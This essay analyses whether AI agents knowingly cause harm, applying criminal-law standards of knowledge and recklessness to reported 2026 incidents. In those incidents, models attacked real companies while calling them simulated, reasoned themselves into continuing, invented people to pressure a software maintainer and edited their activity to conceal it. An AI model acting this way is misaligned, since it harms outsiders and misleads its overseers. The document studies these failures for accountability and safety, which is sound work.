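Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts in Mythos 5's activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the description contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. Anthropic also used a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable sentences.

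Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The 19 per cent could reflect the judgement of the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, rather than Mythos 5's doubts. This is because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model in the published method, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 called most of these tool results real when shown them without context.

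The researchers also found signs of rationalisation in 4 per cent of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. One description read "building a justification for continuing". But the researchers acknowledge that a model arguing that its environment is simulated is literally building a justification, whether or not it believes the argument.

### The research model that stopped

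The internal research model gave more thought to whether its environment was real. After its target disappeared, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was genuine, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It judged that 31 per cent of the evidence pointed to a real system and 38 per cent to a simulation, with most of the rest ambiguous. A fresh copy of the model put the share pointing to a real system at 66 per cent. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion three times out of four.

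For most of the attack, the model said that its targets weren't real, both in its answers to questions and in its chain of thought. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken this as one reason for optimism. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. That rate fell to zero when they replaced the company with a fictitious one, and rose to 100 per cent when they wrote into the model's reasoning that the company was real.

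These results suggest that the model stopped if it was convinced the company was real, but that the name alone rarely convinced it. The report doesn't give the number of continued replays in which the model had first recognised the company as real. Without that number, we can't tell whether the model failed to notice that the company was real or noticed and chose to ignore it.

When the researchers changed the model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of losing its target. The pressure to finish an impossible task therefore seems to have contributed to both its bias and the attack.

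### Is discounted evidence knowledge?

If Mythos 5 sincerely concluded that it was in a simulation, it didn't know that its targets were real, even if it had read evidence that they were and reasoned badly in rejecting it. Similarly, a detective who reads every clue in a case but arrests the wrong person doesn't know who did it. If he read the clues carelessly because he wanted to close the case, we would blame him for that, but we still wouldn't say that he knew who did it.

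Sincere belief comes in degrees, which complicates the verdict on Mythos 5. An agent that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its target is a real company doesn't know that it will do harm, but it knows it is taking a risk. If its estimate is right and it attacks ten such targets, it will hit one real company on average. "Knowingly causes harm" doesn't cover this very well, and criminal law has a separate category for it. Anthropic's term "recklessness" fits better because it requires only that the action could lead to harm.

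The contradictory answers, the effect of the private note and the signals in the activations also give some reason to question whether the belief was sincere. But Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning. It seems most likely that the model had a doubt early on, lost it as it worked, and could recover part of it when asked in the right way.

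At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that a page "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation. If it dropped the doubt because the doubt was in the way, it would resemble Tamias, the bookkeeper who pushes a suspicion about his employer out of his mind, and Zimmerman and Rosen's method would trace its later ignorance to that step. However, Tamias knew that he was ignoring a warning, and nobody has shown the same of Mythos 5.

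Anthropic could call the behaviour misaligned without settling the matter. Under Google DeepMind's precise definition, a tendency to interpret evidence in favour of finishing the task is an intrinsic reason for harm, because it lies in the model and training can change it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with more exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 for the severity of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such exercises out of the released model's training, although it has not found a single root cause of the bias.

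Classifying the case by what would fix it gives the same result. If Mythos 5 had merely lacked information, more information should have helped, but the clues that researchers added did little. The September verdict is therefore sound even if the July claim about belief turns out to be largely true, so the case is a poor example of misalignment that depends on knowledge.

### Which fact Opus 4.7 had to know

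There is little dispute that Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. It wrote that it had reached "a real website", and it described the people in the company's database as real users. When Anthropic interrupted it and asked whether the target was a real operating company, it said yes 89 per cent of the time and said it was unsure the rest of the time.

But it also thought it had permission, and said in 75 per cent of answers that it was authorised to access the system. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47 per cent that it belonged to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 per cent that it belonged to an unrelated company. It reasoned that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the name matched.

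How the break-in is classified therefore depends on which fact a definition requires the system to know. Opus 4.7 knew that a real company would suffer, but it probably didn't know that the attack went against the developer's intent. As Google DeepMind's short definition is worded, not knowing the second fact is enough to make the break-in a mistake.

The model's behaviour also depended on permission. Anthropic edited the transcript in different ways and measured how often the model went on to act against the company's system.

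| What the researchers added | Acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as we would expect if the model already believed it was. The model mostly stopped once it learned that it had no permission, and most of what it still did after the company's notice was only reading.

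When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. But it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays. Much like the retention rule in the payroll case, the missing permission was easy to derive but almost never considered.

Permission from the organisers would not have excused everything. Even if the company had agreed to take part, its users presumably had not agreed to lose their accounts. Opus 4.7 knew that these users were real people, so it arguably did some harm knowingly, whether or not it was right about the arrangement. A definition based only on the developer's intent would not cover this, unless it includes the assumption that no developer intends such harm.

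Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also mistook outside systems for part of its exercise. The model never called its environment simulated or questioned its authority. It had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. Anthropic has examined this case less closely.

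### The three views applied

The table applies the three views to the main incidents. It uses the amended version of the last view, which requires the fact to have reached the process that chose the action, but not to have changed the choice.

| Model and fact | Stored knowledge is enough | The fact must be active | The fact must reach the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the systems were real | Known, if an easy inference counts | Probably active as a possibility when it chose its plan, unclear later | Probably, as a risk that it was willing to run |
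| Research model: the systems were real | Known, if an easy inference counts | Not for most of the attack, but active when it stopped | Yes when it stopped, with no sign of it before |
| Opus 4.7: the company was real | Known | Active | Probably, since it planned around it |
| Opus 4.7: it had no permission | Known, if an easy inference counts | Almost never active | No sign of it |

The view that stored knowledge is enough gives the same verdict in every row if it counts conclusions the model could easily have drawn as stored knowledge. The verdict would then be the same for a model that stopped when it recognised that a company was real and for one that had recognised this from the start and continued. If the view doesn't count such conclusions, it doesn't apply to most of the rows, because the models couldn't have learned about these particular systems in training.

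The other two views distinguish the cases, but most of their verdicts are only probable. Even with the full transcripts, the weights and tools for reading activations, Anthropic couldn't determine what Mythos 5 believed when it published the package. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar incident on 28 July. It had run a security exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused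 the code.

AISI was more cautious about what the agent believed than Anthropic had been five days earlier. It wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. It said its analysis so far gave a mixed picture.

When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The edits show that it expected a reviewer to object, but a simulated reviewer might object too. So although concealment is usually good evidence that an agent has taken in the fact it hides, these edits don't show whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a real person.

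A model can also recognise that a network is real but wrongly believe that the people on it are not. Anthropic later built simulated exercises based on these incidents, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In about a quarter of those harmful runs, it took the infrastructure to be real but the people to be bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both were real. The harm in the AISI case depended on whether there was a person at the other end, so asking only whether the model knew it was on the real internet is too coarse.

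### The October investigations

Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident with simulated tools. They started at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, using the summary it worked from when its text grew too long. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Some copies of the model then continued the task, and others answered questions about it.

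With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every continuation, even with all sixteen additions. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 continuations.

This is the payroll problem in an actual model. Mythos 5 had the information in the text it was working from and drew the right conclusion when asked, but it may not have drawn that conclusion while working on the task. The share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11 to 57 per cent across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested. In the other runs, the model's knowledge of the harm may have been inactive, or active but unstated.

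As with Opus 4.7, being told what was forbidden changed behaviour far more than being told who would suffer. These models may care more about their operators' limits than about harm to outsiders, or a direct order may just be easier to follow than facts from which the model has to draw its own conclusion. An experiment that stated the prohibition and the harm equally bluntly could help separate these explanations.

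The researchers also argue that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning. They listed fifteen clearly invalid arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model tested, including less capable ones. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, though many human programmers keep such files.

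A model that simply expects simulations would also make one-sided errors, so such errors don't prove a motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But that expectation wouldn't explain why, in AISI's replays, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without evidence to support it. A growing commitment to the task would explain that better. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about the causes as relatively indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

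Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked where they said an attack would harm a real person. For some of them, this finding depended on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5.1 was also much more likely to suspect it was in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is genuine.

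Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

Anthropic and AISI have also involved METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic signed an agreement in September that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts too. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, relies solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic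 has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check what Mythos 5 wrote at each step. They would need access to the model to repeat the replays, and access to its weights to examine what it represented internally but did not write.

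## How criminal law grades knowledge, and whether one standard is enough

Judges and juries can't observe what a defendant knew, so criminal law has had to decide what "knowingly" requires and how to prove it. The best-known American answer is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, wrote as a model for state laws. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its rules on states of mind.

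### The four grades

The Code has four grades of culpability. The table gives the test for each grade when a crime involves a harmful result, and applies it to an invented office clerk who shreds boxes containing the only record of what former employees earned.

| Grade | Test for a harmful result | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Shreds the boxes so that former employees can't prove what they earned |
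| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants the shelf space, and knows that the boxes hold the only copies |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks the boxes may well hold the only copies, and doesn't check |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Never thinks about it, although the labels say "payroll" |

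For recklessness and negligence, ignoring or missing the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Proof of a higher grade satisfies any lower one. If a law doesn't specify a grade, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness.

The clerk who only wants the shelf space is the human counterpart of the indifferent agent. She acts knowingly, even though the harm made no difference to her choice.

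The lower three grades differ mainly in how likely the person thought the harm was, and whether they thought of it at all. These grades do little to distinguish how much a fact figured in the person's thinking. The Code requires a person to be "aware" of something but doesn't define awareness, so it's unclear whether a fact that is active but unused would count.

The payroll agent also raises the question of which fact a person has to know. Under the Code, people normally needn't know that their conduct is illegal. A clerk who knows she is destroying payroll records usually can't defend herself by saying she had never heard of the retention rule. By that standard, the main question about the payroll agent would be whether it knew what the folder contained. The standard is sensible for people, who could otherwise benefit from not learning the law, but it is much less useful to a developer,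 who needs to find out whether the agent had the rule in mind.

### High probability and wilful blindness

When an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists, awareness of a high probability that it exists is enough under the Code, unless the person actually believes that it does not. Suppose a suitcase contains drugs. A courier who thinks it very probably does knows this for legal purposes, but one who sincerely believes it is full of books does not, however foolish the belief.

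Courts also use a related doctrine, wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it (Gervais and Nay, 2026, *The Phantom Agent*). The Code's rule doesn't mention avoidance, so a courier who has no key to the suitcase but is nearly sure what is inside satisfies it without having avoided anything.

The agent that skipped a file called "retention_policy" to save time may have been wilfully blind. Under the Code's rule, it knew that the file protected the payroll folder if it thought this very probable, but it was at most reckless if it put the chance at 20 per cent. Mythos 5 in one exchange put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, which is also well short of a high probability. The remaining category is recklessness, the word Anthropic chose, although Anthropic's definition doesn't require the model to be aware of the risk.

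Wilful blindness also helps in judging developers who train their agents not to think about harm. Gervais and Nay argue that if a company could test how an opaque system behaves under stress but declines to, a court may infer that the company had the required knowledge. A developer who deliberately trained its agents to stop representing the retention rule would be an even clearer case. But the doctrine attributes knowledge to the developer and leaves open how to classify what the agent did.

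### Forgotten drugs and weapons

English courts have considered something close to stored but inactive knowledge in cases about people who forgot what they were carrying. In *Regina v Martindale* (1986), a man had put cannabis in his wallet and the wallet in his pocket. The Court of Appeal held that he still possessed the drug even if he had completely forgotten it. Otherwise, the Lord Chief Justice reasoned, people with poor memories would be acquitted where those with good memories would be convicted. This resembles the argument that a standard requiring active knowledge rewards agents that never stop to think.

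The courts came to treat forgetting in the same way for drug possession and for knowingly having a weapon, although these are different offences. In 1961, the Court of Appeal held in Cugullere that a law against having an offensive weapon in public covered only people who *knowingly* had one. Otherwise, an innocent person would be guilty if a fleeing criminal slipped a cosh (a short club) into their pocket. The ruling left unclear whether someone who had forgotten about a weapon still knowingly had it.

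The Court of Appeal gave conflicting answers. In *Regina v Russell* (1985), it accepted that a man who had forgotten about a weapon in his car might not knowingly have it with him. In *Regina v McCalla* (1988), it held the opposite and ruled that the court in *Russell* had overlooked binding authority. Police had found a cosh in McCalla's glove compartment, and he said he had picked it up on a building site a month earlier and forgotten about it. The court upheld his conviction. The High Court later quoted its reasoning, that McCalla "knew that he had it because he had picked it up", in *Bayliss, R (on the application of) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003).

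The reasoning in McCalla depends on what the defendant did a month earlier, not on what was in his memory when the police stopped him, so the case supports the view that stored knowledge is enough less than it seems to. According to Martindale, it wouldn't matter if the memory had disappeared altogether, leaving no stored knowledge. The cases are closer to the tracing that Zimmerman and Rosen describe, in which responsibility goes back to something the person did knowingly.

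The Court of Appeal's *Jolie v R* (2003) makes this clearer. Jolie was driving a car with a kitchen knife under his seat. He said that people had used the knife to start the car after the key went missing, and that the knife had then got lost. The judges pointed out that McCalla and Martindale had each controlled the item when it was put where the police later found it. They suggested that the jury should find that Jolie possessed the knife only if he knew during the drive that it was there, or was responsible for putting it where it got lost.

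An agent that reads the retention policy early in a job and later loses track of it is a little like McCalla. The comparison doesn't fit an agent that learned the rule only in training, because that agent never did anything comparable to picking up the cosh. Disregarding memory also makes more sense for weapons than for facts, because a cosh in a car is dangerous even if the driver has forgotten it, since he may find it during an argument, whereas a forgotten retention rule isn't dangerous in itself.

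The courts also disagreed about whether forgetting could be an excuse. People who carry a blade in public have a defence if they had a good reason for it. In Gregson, judges held in 1992 that forgetfulness might explain why someone had a knife but could never be a good reason for having it. In Jolie, the Court of Appeal was not entirely persuaded. It described a parent who buys a kitchen knife, puts it in the glove compartment out of a child's reach and forgets to take it into the house. Under Gregson, the parent would commit an offence the next time they drove the car. The court concluded that forgetting is not a good reason by itself, but that it may contribute to one when there was an innocent reason for the knife being there.

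### Adding up what employees know

Corporate law has a doctrine for knowledge that no single person holds. James McDonough, a customer of the Bank of New England, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he handed one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it reported none of these until 1985. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, but for this offence prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement.

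In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of a legal requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communication. The appeal judges reasoned that large companies divide information among their employees, and that a company can't claim innocence just because no single employee had all of it.

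Besides pooled knowledge, the conviction required the jury to find that the failure to report was wilful, either because an employee chose not to report or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. There was also evidence that two head tellers each knew the withdrawals were reportable. A former teller testified that one of them had deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

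A model's weights can hold facts without connecting them, as the bank's staff did. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained, for instance, had stored pairs of facts that they couldn't combine without written reasoning. Under the rule applied to the bank, the payroll agent would know that the deletion was unlawful as soon as it had stored the retention rule and read the folder's name.

The analogy is weak, however. The First Circuit pooled only what employees had learned within the scope of their jobs, so something a teller read in a novel at home wouldn't have counted as the bank's knowledge. Nothing comparable limits what training puts into a model's weights. A bank can also use forms, meetings and staff training to combine its employees' knowledge, which makes it fair to hold the bank responsible when it doesn't. A model can't reorganise its own weights, although its developer can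 retrain it.

The doctrine applies more naturally to the company that uses the agent. Suppose the personnel department knows that the law protects the payroll folder, and the IT department knows that an agent is about to delete old folders. The company may well have the knowledge the offence requires, whatever the agent had in mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) also applies the doctrine to people and companies. It proposes inferring a culpable state of mind from the goals that developers and deployers gave a system. The goal "Maximize user engagement at all costs", for example, might be evidence of recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harmful content.

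### What legal scholars propose for AI systems

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider harms that would be crimes if a person caused them, but for which no identifiable person is criminally at fault. They introduce the problem with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online market as part of an art project. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police took it into custody. That case is fairly simple, because US law, for example, would let prosecutors charge the people who supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition. It would be harder to find anyone at fault if a program designed to buy necessities for student rooms bought Ecstasy in a way its developers couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

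Abbott and Sarch argue that a court could coherently say that an AI system knew something. They suggest that a system knows a fact if it has enough of the relevant dispositions, such as answering yes when asked whether the fact is practically certain, revising its plans when it learns otherwise, and behaving as though the fact were true. The payroll agent would say that the law protects payroll records, but during the clean-up it doesn't behave as though this were true. Since Abbott and Sarch don't specify how many dispositions are enough, their test doesn't settle whether the agent knew. They still conclude that punishing AI isn't justified, because modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would achieve much the same with less disruption.

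Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose holding the people and companies that design and use AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of asking what a machine knows. They argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their liberty. If speakers were liable for every honest error about a public figure, for instance, many would keep quiet. Today's AI programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear of a lawsuit, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Where a law requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

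On this approach, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable care when it let an agent delete its files. Whether the agent stored, represented or used the retention rule would make no difference. This seems right for compensation, because the former employees lose the same records in every version of the case.

Gervais and Nay reply that Ayres and Balkin are wrong to start from the claim that AI systems have no intentions. They argue that legal intent has never simply described what is in a mind, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, while still holding people and companies responsible for it. They agree that the law should not punish the systems.

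Gervais and Nay also think that an agent's behaviour can show what its deployer should have expected. In one experiment, they asked an agent to build a server and then introduced a series of failures, such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent kept pursuing its goal and changed its strategy in response. They argue that companies aware of such persistence may be reckless if they release agents into high-risk areas without adequate safeguards.

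Objective standards depend on what people could foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this makes negligence hard to apply to users of AI agents, though it may become easier as the risks become common knowledge. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because the exact way an agent caused an injury was new. The break-ins of 2026 support this, because developers can now foresee that agents in security tests may attack outsiders, even if they can't predict how.

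### Three purposes for the word "knowingly"

A developer repairing the payroll agent needs to find where the retention rule stopped having an effect, because the right repair depends on that.

An overseer watching the agent's activations only has to decide whether to stop the deletion. An active fact is useful here even if the agent isn't using it. If a probe detects "this folder is protected", the overseer should pause the job without first finding out whether the agent would have taken the fact into account. A false alarm delays the job by a few minutes, which is better than risking the only copy of the records. A fact that is merely stored doesn't help, because it looks the same whether the agent is deleting payroll records or holiday photographs.

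An AI system's knowledge may not matter to a court. *AI and the Law* (Law Commission of England and Wales, 2025) discusses a company whose AI system sends investors messages that no one checks. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence, but the knowledge that counts is that of the relevant person or company, not the AI system. What the system represented could still matter as evidence. If the developer's probes had repeatedly detected that the system represented its statements as false, the developer would find it hard to claim that it had no warning.

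So the three can reasonably disagree about a single deletion. If the rule was active but had no effect on what the agent did, the overseer can say the agent had the information, the developer can say the agent never considered it, and the court can find the company liable without deciding which of them is right.

### Grades, one threshold or remedies

The table classifies the payroll cases in three ways. The threshold column uses the amended standard, under which a system causes harm knowingly if the relevant fact reached the process that chose the action. In the second row, the agent represented the fact but never read it when choosing.

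| Case | Grades like the Code's | One threshold | By remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was only stored | Negligence, if a competent agent would have recalled it | Mistake | Remind the agent |
| The rule was represented but unread | Probably negligence | Mistake | Make the agent check the rule before deleting |
| The agent used the rule and left the folder until last | Knowledge, or recklessness if it was unsure of the harm | Misalignment | Change its priorities |
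| The indifferent agent foresaw the harm and gave it no weight | Knowledge | Misalignment | Change its priorities |

None of the four is a case of purpose, because no agent wanted the records gone for their own sake.

The main argument for grades is that they keep information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that manufacturers should face a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the agents cause it negligently or by accident. To find evidence of intention, the paper compares the probability of an outcome under the agent's behaviour with the highest probability the agent could have achieved. This comparison could help identify purpose, but not the lower grades. An agent that always deletes the payroll folder makes the loss as likely as possible, whether it is malicious, indifferent or ignorant of the rule.

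The Code's grades also put the first two rows of the table together, although those agents need different repairs. Developers would do better to record separately whether the fact was stored, represented or available to the choice, and how likely the agent thought the harm was. Both matter in the case of Mythos 5. The possibility that its targets were real was probably available to its choice, but by then it seems to have thought the possibility unlikely.

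The main argument for a single threshold is that it makes reports comparable. If one laboratory counts every harm its model had the stored facts to foresee, and another counts only the harms its model took into account, nobody can compare their figures. A fixed threshold also prevents a company from choosing the standard after an incident, which is tempting when the label affects whether the company discloses the incident. Investigators also often lack the evidence to make fine distinctions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

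These are good reasons to publish a headline figure, but laboratories can publish the grades as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents cause 40 harmful deletions. In 2 the agent was practically certain of the harm, in 10 it saw a serious risk, and in 28 it considered neither. Counting only knowledge gives 2, while including recklessness gives 12. If the developer publishes only the 2, readers can't work out the 12. The Code also combines grades with a threshold, since recklessness is enough when a law names no grade. A report with grades would also need an "unknown" category, which might be the largest.

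Developers can often classify by remedy without reading activations, by repeating the job with a reminder and seeing whether the agent spares the folder. This method also fits Google DeepMind's purpose in grouping harms. But the result depends on which remedies the developer tries. A reminder of the rules stopped Mythos 5 much less often when a few of the model's own turns came after it, so the same behaviour could count as a lack of information or as bad priorities, depending on where the developer put the reminder.

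Focusing on remedies can also obscure that one agent is more dangerous than another. Taking away the agent's permission to delete files would have saved the payroll folder in all four cases. But the indifferent agent is likely to disregard foreseeable harm in its next job too, while an agent that failed to recall one rule may do that job well. An employer would want to know which kind of agent it has before giving it access to anything else.

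If laboratories need a single threshold for public reports, recklessness is a better choice than knowledge. They could count a harm as misalignment when the possibility of serious harm entered into the agent's decision and the agent went ahead without a good reason. This would include the indifferent agent and the one that left the payroll folder until last. It would also include an agent that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is attacking a real company, which would not count under a threshold of practical certainty. Harms below the recklessness threshold would still need repairs, and some would come from faults in training. A developer that trained its agents never to consider the law would have few reckless deletions to report, so the report should also include the total number of harmful deletions.
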